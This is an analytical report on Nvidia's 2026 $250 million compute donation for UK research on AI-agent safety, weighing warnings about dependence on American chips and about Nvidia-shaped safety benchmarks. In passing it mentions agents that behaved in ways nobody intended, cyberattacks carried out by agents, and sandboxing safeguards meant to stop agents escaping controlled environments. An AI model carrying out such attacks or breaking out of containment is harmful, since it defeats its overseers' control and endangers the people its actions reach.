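# The warning that Nvidia's 2026 gift of computing power for UK AI safety research deepens dependence on American technology

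## What Nvidia pledged and who receives it

On 13 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips behind today's AI, pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Two days later the London business newspaper City AM published *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026), which reported a warning that the gift could deepen Britain's dependence on American technology and let Nvidia shape how researchers measure safety.

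The gift consists of compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI systems. Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Serious work on advanced models can take hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once. Few university departments can buy that many, so researchers mostly rent time in a commercial data centre or apply for a share of a public supercomputer.

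An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or email, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to fix a faulty program may open files, run code, look things up online and write to a colleague before anyone checks its work, so a misunderstanding can lead to a deleted database. Testing agents takes a lot of compute because testers have to run them through whole tasks many times, often while using other models to attack them. Researchers commonly compare systems or safeguards by scoring the results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the people who choose the tasks and the rule have a large say in what counts as safe.

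The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the British ministry in charge of AI policy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of DSIT, tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), AISI was one of the first state-backed bodies of its kind, and Britain, which has no major AI developer at home, relies on it in seeking a leading role in evaluation. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

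### The terms of the pledge

Nvidia calls the gift a "compute donation". Researchers will get access to machines but no cash. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the gift amounts to $50 million of compute a year, provided through UK-based Nvidia Cloud Partners, which are companies that rent out computing on Nvidia hardware. The machines will be in Britain.

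Dina also observed that $250 million is the value of the donation, not its price. If, for illustration, Nvidia values an hour on one GPU at $2, then $50 million buys 25 million GPU-hours a year, or about 2,850 GPUs running day and night. At $4 an hour, it buys half as many. The value to researchers also differs from the cost to Nvidia, which may supply capacity that would otherwise stand idle or buy it from a partner at a discount. The dollar figure therefore gives a rough idea of scale, but a laboratory cannot work out from it alone how many experiments it will be able to run.

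Nvidia is paying for access to compute that its partners sell and that runs on its own chips, an arrangement Dina remarked on. The gift therefore determines at least the chip supplier, whereas a laboratory could have used a cash grant of the same size to rent from any cloud company, use another maker's chips or hire an engineer.

The pledged computing power will support research on secure agents, ways of countering threats to them, and the security of open models, whose inner parameters anyone can download and alter. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), researchers will also test threats in controlled environments and develop reproducible evaluation measures, partly using two Nvidia products, OpenShell and Sentry. Nvidia already had a commercial interest in this field. Two weeks before the pledge, it had launched safeguards meant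 to stop agents from breaking out of controlled environments, as Koopman reported in *Nvidia launches AI agent safeguards alongside record buyback* (2026).

Many other details were still undecided when people first praised or criticised the gift. Nvidia had yet to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms, and Dina found that nobody had signed a contract for any of it. These decisions bear on the warning. The technical design could cover only the choice of chip, or also the software that researchers must use. The commercial terms could cover only who pays the cloud companies, or also publication, data and the ownership of results. Radar Digital noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how much each laboratory would get either. A day after the British coverage began, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) still described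 the cloud partners and their terms as unsettled. On 22 October, Carrillo (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, published in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, that the College had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

Accounts differ on the date of the pledge. Targeted News Service, an agency that redistributes press releases, gives Nvidia's release a dateline of Santa Clara, California, 13 October. Several outlets date the announcement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, to Wednesday 14 October, the morning British readers first saw the news. The time difference probably explains this, because California is eight hours behind Britain in October, so anything Nvidia posted there after 4pm on the 13th appeared in Britain on the 14th. Carrillo's date of 15 October is a mistake, since the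 story had been published the day before.

### The universities that will use it

Most of the compute is for the wider research community in Britain. Accounts differ slightly on who that includes. Dina and Radar Digital describe it as people working on AI safety, while Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), which carries an Indian news agency's report of Nvidia's statement, refers to the wider AI research community. The narrower reading fits the stated purpose better, but it leaves open who will choose between applicants and on what grounds.

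The smaller part goes to three named recipients. One is the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD, which Jakob Foerster leads at the University of Oxford with partners at University College London (UCL) and Imperial. Research on "open-ended" learning studies systems that keep acquiring skills as they meet new situations, whereas most current models learn the bulk of what they know in one long training run. According to UKTN's *UK backs new AI research labs in Oxford and London with £60m* (2026), BOLD aims to develop systems that learn more efficiently, adapt to new situations and navigate physical spaces. The roboticist Antoine Cully leads Imperial's group in BOLD, and Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* describes its goal as tools that go beyond large language models such as ChatGPT, with uses in robotics, engineering, healthcare and scientific discovery. More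 than 350 people attended the new laboratory's launch event, and the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* shows that it is still recruiting partners and fellows.

UCL leads the second laboratory, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), together with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. It studies open-source AI, which others may inspect, use and modify. According to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public agency for funding research, the lab's starting point is that modern AI relies heavily on a few popular architectures, the basic designs on which developers build their models. SOFAIR's researchers want to develop new ones. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, these should run on "widely accessible hardware" rather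 than in the vast data centres that a handful of large technology companies dominate.

SOFAIR will receive time in big data centres, on the dominant supplier's chips, even though it hopes to make AI less reliant on such centres. The two are compatible because researchers often need a large machine to find out whether a lighter design performs as well as a heavy one. The gift could therefore help to produce technology that would reduce dependence, and this possibility has to be considered when judging whether the gift deepens it.

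Imperial College London is the third recipient, both directly and through BOLD. Its part is safety engineering and robotics, the only one of the three descriptions that mentions safety. The government set up BOLD and SOFAIR for other purposes, including lower cost, according to the title of DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* (2026). The full title also mentions more reliable AI, which overlaps considerably with safety. Nvidia and the universities had not described the projects that will determine how much of the two laboratories' compute goes to testing agents.

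The named recipients are universities, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is not one of them. The summary line of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), an Austrian agency report, states that Nvidia supports AISI, but the article itself describes the compute as being for British experts in general and mentions AISI separately, for its high reputation. Radar Digital also treats AISI as an existing body separate from the pledge. AISI staff might conceivably use the share for the wider community, but nothing in the announced terms provides for this. This matters to the warning because a chipmaker has a less direct route to national safety testing if it equips university laboratories than if it equips the state's own testers.

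### The public money already there

In June 2026 the government committed up to £60 million over six years to the two laboratories, neither of which Nvidia created. The money comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds engineering, computing and the physical sciences. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) gives the same total, and Ntumba puts BOLD's part at £30 million, which would leave about as much for SOFAIR. According to DSIT, the funding is part of UKRI's four-year, £1.6 billion AI strategy. Under that strategy, UKRI has earmarked £2 million per laboratory to support at least ten doctoral students at each.

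The £60 million of public funding, spread evenly over six years, comes to £10 million a year for the two laboratories combined. Nvidia's $50 million a year is several times that at any recent exchange rate, but most of its compute will go elsewhere and the share for BOLD and SOFAIR is unknown, so the figures do not show that Nvidia outspends the British state on these researchers. Public money also covers expenses that donated compute cannot, above all salaries. The public funding came with computing power too, which Computer Weekly valued at tens of millions of pounds. The two laboratories had staff and some machines before Nvidia's offer, and Radar Digital reports that the new programme adds to the public funding rather than replacing any of it.

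### The announcements around it

The pledge was one of several that Huang made that month. Five days earlier, Nvidia had committed $1 billion over five years, four times the British sum, to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers. On the Tuesday, Huang was in Paris, promising $2 billion of European investments within a week, with London and Berlin next on his tour. Dina could not establish whether the British $250 million counts towards that $2 billion. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, had already promised Britain up to £2 billion over five years, including direct stakes in startups, at London Tech Week in June. Nvidia pledged nothing there.

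Nvidia also plans to invest in five UK startups. Huang announced the investments at an event in London on the evening of 14 October, which Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) covered, and Koopman specifies that they are to be minority stakes. Boltz develops AI models of biological molecules for drug discovery. Foresight forecasts risks to infrastructure, and Hiverge is building an AI tool that improves algorithms. Prima Mente trains models on biological data to study neurodegenerative diseases. Riverlane works on error correction for quantum computers, whose calculations go wrong too often to be useful without it. Going by EconoTimes' descriptions, none of the five has testing AI agents as its main business. The stakes are commercial investments, so they should not be counted in what Nvidia gave to safety research, although they were announced in the same week as the research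 donation and shared a headline with it.

The research focuses on agents for obvious reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had disclosed cases in which their agents behaved in ways nobody intended, and The News International linked the closer scrutiny of AI safety to those disclosures. The Austrian report likewise traced months of public argument about the dangers of AI to a series of cyberattacks by agents. Huang said in his statement that "AI capability and safety must advance together."

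Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the donated computing power would help British researchers to lead. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the donation a vote of confidence in the country's research and said it would help to build "a distinctly British AI future". He also connected it with Britain's presidency of the G20.

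## What the warning in City AM claims

Saskia Koopman, a technology reporter at City AM, opened her article of 15 October 2026 by writing that the gift risks deepening Britain's dependence on American technology "unless ministers ensure researchers retain control over safety standards". The wording is hers, but she attributes the view to "analysts".

She then quotes a narrower warning from Indranil Bandyopadhyay, a principal analyst at Forrester, an American technology research and advisory firm. He told her that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". A stack is the set of layers an AI system runs on, from the chips and their software up to the cloud service, the model and the tools around it. He was suggesting that if researchers build their tests of AI agents on Nvidia's stack, the tests may come to measure safety in the way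 that Nvidia's products approach it.

Bandyopadhyay wanted AISI and DSIT to insist on open publication and tie the work to the national evaluation agenda. Britain, "and Nvidia less so", would then decide what "safe agents" means. Koopman reports that Bandyopadhyay also thought the gift strengthened Britain's position in AI safety, but that it raised questions about Nvidia's influence over the research behind future safeguards.

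Chris Beauchamp of the online trading company IG, the other analyst Koopman quotes, described the research pledge and the startup investments together as a co-ordinated bet on Britain as an AI hub. He said they help to build "goodwill with governments" while demonstrating a commitment to safety. His comment is about what Nvidia gains. It could be indirectly relevant to the warning, since ministers who feel grateful to a donor may be slow to demand the conditions Bandyopadhyay wants, but Beauchamp is not quoted as saying this.

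### Two claims under one headline

The headline refers to a warning over "foreign dependence", while Bandyopadhyay's quoted words are about benchmarks and who defines safety. The first worry, which this report calls the supply claim, is that the gift makes Britain rely more heavily on American technology. The second, the standards claim, is that it gives an American company influence over what counts as a safe agent.

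Dependence on Nvidia's chips could exist without benchmarks that favour the company, and such benchmarks could exist without the dependence. A laboratory that runs everything on Nvidia chips could still write a benchmark that treats all companies' safeguards alike and publish it in full. A laboratory with British-designed chips could adopt a benchmark that favours Nvidia's products because everyone else in the field uses it.

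Koopman's opening sentence conflates the claims. The danger it describes is dependence on American technology and the remedy is control over safety standards, but researchers with complete control over those standards would still run their tests on Nvidia's chips. The sentence also differs from Bandyopadhyay's advice, because Koopman has researchers keeping control, whereas Bandyopadhyay wants two government bodies to set conditions. If DSIT ties a laboratory's work to a national agenda, the laboratory may depend less on Nvidia but also have less freedom to choose its own questions.

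### The supply claim

Neither Koopman nor Bandyopadhyay set out an argument for the supply claim step by step. For the headline to be true, something like this has to hold:

1. The donated compute runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company.
2. British researchers who use it will rely on American technology more than they would have done without the gift.
3. They will be unable to replace that technology in useful time at a bearable cost.
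4. The effect is large enough to matter to Britain as a whole, beyond the laboratories concerned.

Conclusion: the gift deepens Britain's dependence on American technology.

Nobody disputes premise 1. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which compares what will happen with what would have happened without the gift. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol already runs on Nvidia chips, as Dina pointed out, so a researcher who moves from Isambard to a donated machine keeps the same supplier. A laboratory that would otherwise have chosen AMD's chips would also have relied on an American company. And if Koopman is right that the state would have found these resources difficult to fund, some of the experiments might never have taken place without the gift. Those extra experiments would deepen dependence on American technology only to the extent that laboratories came to plan around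 the donated computing power.

Evidence for premise 2 would include a laboratory dropping a plan to use non-American hardware, rewriting its software so that it works only on Nvidia's, or hiring staff for a programme of experiments that it could not afford after the five years end. Records showing that the same groups already ran nearly all their work on Nvidia chips, and would have continued to, would be strong evidence against the premise. For premise 3, the useful evidence is how much time and money it takes to move a real project to another supplier. Testing premise 4 requires comparing the donated compute with all the other compute that British researchers use.

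When people talk about dependence, they usually have in mind a sudden loss of access. In a Guardian interview published on 10 October, a few days before the pledge, George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, said that the country should not depend solely on systems that others could restrict or switch off. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) explained that Washington had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models for a time in June. Williamson was not discussing Nvidia's gift, and he proposed in response that the institute might build smaller, nationally owned models for startups. But his example gives the supply claim a practical meaning: dependence matters if a supplier, or the government it answers to, can withdraw something that British researchers cannot quickly replace.

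### The standards claim

Bandyopadhyay's remarks provide more of the material for this argument, although parts of it still have to be filled in:

5. Researchers will do much of the work on the donated compute with Nvidia's own tools.
6. Researchers who work mainly with one company's tools tend to produce benchmarks that reflect those tools.
7. Researchers who receive support from a company tend to choose questions, methods or conclusions that suit it.
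8. The people who decide whether an agent is safe enough to use will adopt the resulting benchmarks without correcting the slant.

Conclusion: the gift gives Nvidia influence over what counts as a safe agent.

According to the argument, Nvidia could influence the research in two ways. Using Nvidia's tools could shape the researchers' work even if nobody at the company intended it (premises 5 and 6). The relationship between donor and recipient could also influence researchers who never used Nvidia's software (premise 7). Either influence would be enough to produce slanted benchmarks, but those benchmarks would have to spread (premise 8) before they affected anyone outside the laboratory.

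Only premise 6 comes directly from Bandyopadhyay's quoted words, and he put it more cautiously, saying that such researchers "may" produce benchmarks of this kind. That claim is easy to accept, but it supports only the conclusion that Nvidia may gain influence. Premise 7 is one way of reading Koopman's paraphrase about Nvidia's influence over research. Premise 8 is implicit in his advice to tie the work to a national agenda, since a slanted benchmark would be little reason to worry if nobody used it.

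The plans that Radar Digital described give premise 5 some support because they include work with OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a runtime, the software environment in which an agent operates, and Sentry is a reference design, a blueprint that other companies can build from. In September, Nvidia and more than 100 partners had launched an open platform for agent safety. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) describes it as built around runtime sandboxing and hardware monitoring. Sandboxing confines a running agent to the files and services that its operator allows.

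A benchmark could reflect such a stack through the choice of what to measure. Suppose that researchers score agents by how reliably the surrounding system stops them once they misbehave. A company that sells sandboxes and monitoring hardware will do well. A developer who has focused on training an agent that rarely misbehaves may get little credit, because the test starts only after that training has failed. The benchmark would be slanted even if nobody cheated and every result was accurate.

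The standards claim depends most on premise 6, which researchers could test directly by running the same agents and safeguards in Nvidia's environment and in a comparable one from another company, then scoring both sets of runs by the same rule. If the ranking changed substantially, the tools would be affecting the results. If it stayed the same across several benchmarks, premise 6 would look weak, at least for the software layer. This test would miss the slant in the invented example, because the scoring rule itself favours containment. To find that slant, researchers would have to compare benchmarks written by groups that use different tools and see whether the groups chose to measure different things.

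The contracts will largely show whether premise 5 is true, because researchers who are allowed to install any software have less reason to build on OpenShell. Testing premise 7 requires comparing research done with company support to research done without it. The evidence on premise 8 would be whether AISI, a regulator or large buyers use a benchmark from the programme to approve agents, and whether they compared it with other benchmarks first.

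### Who gave the warning

Koopman quotes two analysts on the research pledge, but only one of them gives the warning. Her plural "analysts" implies more support for it than her quotations show. The word "sparks" in the headline also suggests a public reaction, but Bandyopadhyay made his comments to the newspaper.

Bandyopadhyay wrote in *Meet The New Analyst Covering AI And Insurance* that he had trained in computer science, worked as a programmer and consultant on banking systems, and been chief information officer at insurance companies. At Forrester he was to cover data science, AI and financial services, particularly insurance. Someone who has bought software for an insurer probably knows how a supplier's tools shape the work its customers do with them. His background gives less reason to defer to him on how researchers design safety benchmarks or how Britain funds science.

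Forrester also has an interest in the subject. It advises both sellers and buyers of technology, according to TechTarget's *Somak Roy*, a profile of one of its analysts, and buyers pay for advice about relying on a single supplier. When Nvidia announced in November that Huang had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect, Stephanie Balaouras of Forrester told technology leaders to confront their "AI concentration risk". In her post, one of Forrester's *Featured Blogs*, she called Nvidia the world's most important supplier of AI chips. But Forrester also has reason to avoid offending the technology vendors it sells to. These interests don't count against premise 6, which researchers can check regardless of who proposed it, but they do mean that the warning should get little credit merely for coming from an analyst.

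### How others responded to the pledge

The day before Koopman's article, Dina remarked on the gift's commercial structure and added that ministers "welcomed it anyway". That structure is more relevant to the supply claim than to the one about benchmarks. The ministers' statements predate the City AM article and deal with the gift's benefits. According to trend.at, Narayan, the AI minister, said that Nvidia's support would help to make future AI safe and serve humanity's interests. The News International wrote approvingly of the pledge as part of an effort by Nvidia to work with regulators and universities. A week after the City AM article, Carrillo reported the gift to readers at Imperial, one of the recipients, without mentioning the criticism. If any MP or AI safety researcher publicly endorsed or rejected the warning about this pledge, it attracted little notice.

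Huang himself said in London on 14 October that Britain could not rely on proprietary models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for "mission critical" work (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*). His reasons included trust, sovereignty and control. He recommended open models instead, though he thought an opaque service was fine for less important tasks.

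The advice suits Nvidia. Ingham noted that the company had agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, a platform for open models, for $12.93 billion, and that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in their own chips. Huang's reasoning also covers only the model. A user who replaces a proprietary model with an open one still needs chips to run it, and will probably use Nvidia's. Relying on chips is somewhat different, because a chip that someone owns keeps working after a dispute with its maker, whereas a company can cut off access to a hosted model overnight. But British researchers will not own the donated machines, and will have access to them only for as long as the terms allow.

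The supply claim is older than this pledge. After large American technology companies announced investments in Britain during a visit by President Trump, Hüsch wrote in *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments* that Britain could not achieve its technological ambitions without American funding, and that this dependence conflicted with its wish for sovereign technologies. Hüsch is a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. A longer RUSI commentary, *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, raised the possibility that American money could also compromise Britain's independence in making policy, and noted that some of the investors had lobbied against British regulation of online services. Beauchamp's remark about goodwill might prompt a similar worry, although the sums and kinds of investment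 were different.

### An earlier warning about Nvidia

The closest precedent dates from June 2025, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, introduced Huang at London Tech Week and announced a partnership with Nvidia. DSIT and the company had signed a memorandum on AI and advanced connectivity (technologies such as future mobile networks). Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and NVIDIA* (2025), DSIT would connect Nvidia with leading British universities. Researchers would get Nvidia's tools, training and a platform for simulating networks, according to UKTN's *What is in the UK-NVIDIA deal?*. As with the 2026 gift, Nvidia was offering British academics the means to do research on its own technology.

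Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, called the agreement "a real step forward" and expected the training to help close skills gaps. He also said that long-term resilience required looking carefully at Britain's reliance on external computing power. Alongside global partnerships, he wanted more investment in local infrastructure, open standards and technologies that Britain could help to shape.

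Boost, like Bandyopadhyay, welcomed Nvidia's offer with a caution. But his main concern was supply, and he wanted Britain to build more of its own infrastructure so that it would have an alternative. Publishing benchmarks, as Bandyopadhyay recommends, would not solve that problem. Boost's "open standards" may not concern safety either. In cloud computing, the phrase usually refers to shared technical rules that let customers move their work from one supplier to another, which would bear on premise 3. Boost also had a commercial stake, since Civo sells cloud computing and stood to gain if Britain spent more on local suppliers.

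## Whether the pledge makes Britain more dependent

A user depends on a supplier if it relies on that supplier and can't replace it in time at a price it can afford. Reliance alone is often harmless. A laboratory that rents Nvidia GPUs by the hour relies on Nvidia, but it doesn't depend on Nvidia if it could run the same experiments next week on another maker's chips for about the same price. It would depend on Nvidia if it were halfway through a study that needed 500 GPUs at once and nobody else could supply them before the grant ran out.

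Lock-in occurs when using one supplier's products makes it more expensive to switch to another's. A team that spends three years writing programs only for Nvidia chips will have to pay engineers to rewrite them before it can switch, and that expense can turn ordinary reliance into dependence. Leverage is the ability to get something from people by threatening to make them worse off. For example, according to the RUSI commentary on American investment, President Trump suggested tariffs on countries that try to tax American digital services. Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if its threat to cut the customer off is believable.

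British researchers relied heavily on Nvidia before October 2026, so the supply claim has to rest on what the gift adds.

### The chips Britain already uses

The government's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers that researchers and smaller companies can use for free. According to the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Nvidia supplied 84% of the chips in these two machines, but because the chips differ in power, this figure is only a rough guide to its share of the computing power.

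Cambridge has since added Zenith, which uses AMD chips. When the government announced the £36 million investment, it expected the centre's computing power to rise sixfold, and insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) noted that AIRR had never offered AMD chips before. The government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) page names five partner companies (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia), all American.

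The next public machine for AI is meant to use chips from more than one supplier. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible host sites, describes a £750 million system with a first phase in early 2028 and full service in the 2029–30 financial year. DSIT plans to spend £400 million of that on newer kinds of chip, most of them specialised for inference (running a trained model). The remaining £350 million must cover both the data centre and chips from an established maker. A separate national supercomputer, for general science, is under construction in Edinburgh at a cost of up to £750 million. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gives next autumn as the completion date. In July UKRI (2026) withdrew a £275 million contract for that service from the normal procurement process, citing government guidance on national security. Koopman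 (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that some British technology executives want much more capacity under British control and asked the government in September for over £20 billion.

Nvidia's position is even stronger outside the public machines. Its data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in one quarter, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. In recent years analysts have usually put its share of the data-centre AI chip market above 80%, though the figure depends on whether they count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds.

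Nvidia also has much larger plans for Britain than the research gift. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres, with up to 120,000 of its Blackwell GPUs, by the end of 2026. The British company Nscale was to install up to 60,000 of them. Over 24,000 would go into a supercomputer for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, and others would go into Stargate UK, a project with OpenAI.

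Much of this is late. OpenAI had said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly 31,000 over time. Stargate UK missed that date, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*. OpenAI paused the project in April and blamed energy costs and regulation, according to Quartz (2026). Computer Weekly found no construction under way at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named, and no planning applications for it. According to *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026), the Loughton site was still waiting in July for a 90-megawatt grid connection, which will not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. Together, the Loughton machine and the first stage of Stargate UK were to hold about 32,000 GPUs, over a quarter of the 120,000.

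Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, published for London Tech Week in June 2026, mostly lists plans. Nvidia reported that twice as many cloud providers were "planning to deploy" in Britain as a year before. Nebius had announced three sites that should reach 65 megawatts in 2027, and BT and Nscale had announced plans for three more. Nvidia did not state how many of the 120,000 GPUs were running. Britain's existing reliance is therefore smaller than the 2025 announcements implied, although nearly all the planned capacity would add to it.

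### How much computing the gift buys

Dividing the yearly value of the gift by the cost of renting one GPU for a year gives a rough idea of its size:

GPUs running all year = annual value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760)

At $3 an hour, one GPU costs $26,280 over the 8,760 hours in a year, so $50 million pays for about 1,900 GPUs for that long.

Actual prices vary widely. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for the newest chips and $1.60 for the previous generation, which includes Nvidia's widely used H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the H100 alone at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. IntuitionLabs found rates of up to $14.24 an hour in September for GPUs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies.

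| Price per GPU-hour | What the price represents | GPUs running all year | Share of Isambard-AI's 5,448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Median for the older generation (Sarı) | about 3,570 | 65% |
| $3.00 | Illustration | about 1,900 | 35% |
| $5.45 | Median for the newest chips (Sarı) | about 1,050 | 19% |
| $14.24 | Highest rate at the three largest clouds (IntuitionLabs) | about 400 | 7% |

The gift thus amounts to between a small part and about two-thirds of Britain's largest public AI machine. The lower chip counts understate it if the donated chips are new. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can on paper do more than twice as many calculations per second as an H100, which is from the same generation as the GPUs in Isambard-AI. About 1,050 B200s might therefore do the work of 2,300 H100s.

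How Nvidia valued the gift matters at least as much. If it counted each hour at $14.24 when researchers could have rented a similar chip for $5.45, the gift would be worth to them less than 40% of its stated value. Nvidia has not published a breakdown of the $8 billion it says it put into Europe over the past year either, as Dina noted, so its earlier announcements don't show how it might have valued this gift.

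It also matters whether Nvidia promises a sum of money or a number of machines. The investor Tomasz Tunguz recorded the price of renting a B200 chip rising from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. $50 million a year would have paid for about 2,470 of these chips at the March price, but only about 1,150 at the mid-April price. If the contracts fix only the dollar value and follow market prices, researchers will get less computing power when prices rise.

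The gift is a lot of computing for the people who receive it. At $3 an hour, it comes to almost 17 million GPU-hours a year. In the summer of 2026, researchers and companies across many fields of science competed for up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI through the government's *AI open access call*. The gift is small on a national scale, since 1,900 GPUs would be under 2% of the number that Nvidia and its partners planned to install by the end of 2026. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise of the supply claim, that the effect is large enough to matter to Britain as a whole. Particular laboratories could still become dependent.

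### How the reliance could hurt researchers

The most predictable way for the researchers to lose the machines is for the gift to end. Nvidia has promised five years of computing power and has no duty to extend it. It may not yet be bound to provide any, because under English law a promise to make a gift is generally unenforceable unless the donor makes it in a deed or receives something in return, and nobody had signed a contract when the company announced the pledge. Stargate UK is the nearest precedent, although it was a commercial project, and OpenAI broke no promise by pausing it because it had only undertaken to explore it. The high energy costs that OpenAI complained of will also affect the companies that host Nvidia's donated machines in Britain, and could make each hour of computing more expensive.

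Nvidia or its cloud partners could also change the terms while the gift is running. How far they could go depends on the contracts, and a customer who pays nothing has little bargaining power. Nvidia has tightened its terms on existing users before. At the end of 2017, it changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most uses in data centres, where some researchers had been using the cards as a cheap substitute for its professional chips. The owners had already paid for the cards but needed the drivers to use them.

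Public machines carry a similar risk. Under the open access call's rules, UKRI and the government may pause a project's access to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help reschedule the work. British ministers are accountable to Parliament for such interruptions, though this may reassure the country more than researchers with deadlines.

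The American government can legally restrict supply regardless of what Nvidia wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence before anyone ships an advanced AI chip to a given country. It can do this even for chips made in Taiwan with American technology, or resold from one foreign country to another. In October 2022 Washington used these powers to cut China off from Nvidia's best chips. A January 2025 rule would have limited sales to most of the world, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, but largely exempted Britain and 17 other places. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

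Britain has so far had favourable treatment under US export rules, and American companies continued to announce new British data centres in 2026. A US export ban would block new chips and might block repairs and software updates. GPUs already in British data centres would keep working, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switches". Choosing AMD or Intel would not protect Britain, because the same rules apply to them.

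American AI services are more exposed to a US cutoff than chips are. When Washington blocked Anthropic's top models in June, a British team testing agents built on those models would have lost access to the agents even if all its GPUs were running. Researchers who work on American models face this risk with or without Nvidia's gift. The gift might reduce it slightly, since they can run open models on the donated machines without foreign permission.

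### The cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA, launched in 2007, is Nvidia's software platform for general computing on its GPUs, and it works only on Nvidia's chips. Whether it locks researchers in depends on how directly they program the chip. Most use PyTorch, a free toolkit that hides the differences between makers' chips. PyTorch passes calculations to lower-level libraries, which come from CUDA on an Nvidia machine and from a rival platform, ROCm, on an AMD one. A team that has written everything in PyTorch may therefore have to change little of its code to move from Nvidia to AMD.

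Code is harder to move to other makers' chips when researchers write their own low-level routines in CUDA to gain speed, or build on an Nvidia library that has no equivalent elsewhere. AMD offers a tool that translates much of this code automatically, but programmers still have to fix what it misses and tune the result, because a routine that is fast on one chip can be slow on another. Nvidia's licence also forbids decompiling the output of its CUDA tools to run it on other makers' chips.

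The work needed to move software from Nvidia chips to another maker's can vary widely. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained its OLMo language model once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips and got nearly identical results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found it harder to move from Summit, a supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs, to Frontier, which has AMD ones. American laboratories spent years preparing their scientific programs for the change, with a large federal budget.

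Some British projects already rely on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia's *The AI Makers* describes six national projects on Isambard-AI, three of which use the company's own models or software. For example, a Cambridge group training models of atomic interactions uses Nvidia's cuEquivariance library, and a Manchester pollution model uses Nvidia's weather software. Nvidia chose these examples to advertise its products, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that researchers can build on its software without any gift.

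Safety research on agents should be easier to move to other chips than most of this work. Testers spend much of their computing time running finished models repeatedly, and the common free programs for doing so also support AMD chips. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the testers' own code may not use a GPU at all. Projects that retrain open models at scale, or invent new architectures as SOFAIR intends to, are more likely to need low-level code. Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry could create a different kind of lock-in if researchers build their tests around them, and could also affect what the tests measure.

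DSIT wants its planned mixed machine to run new kinds of chip beside established ones. Laboratories that write software only for donated Nvidia GPUs in the years before it is ready may be able to use only part of it.

### What the gift adds

Supporters of the gift can reply that many of these researchers would have used Nvidia chips anyway, and that a gift is easier to give up than a purchase. A university can stop using free computing hours whenever something better comes along, but if it had bought a supercomputer, it would want to use the machine for years.

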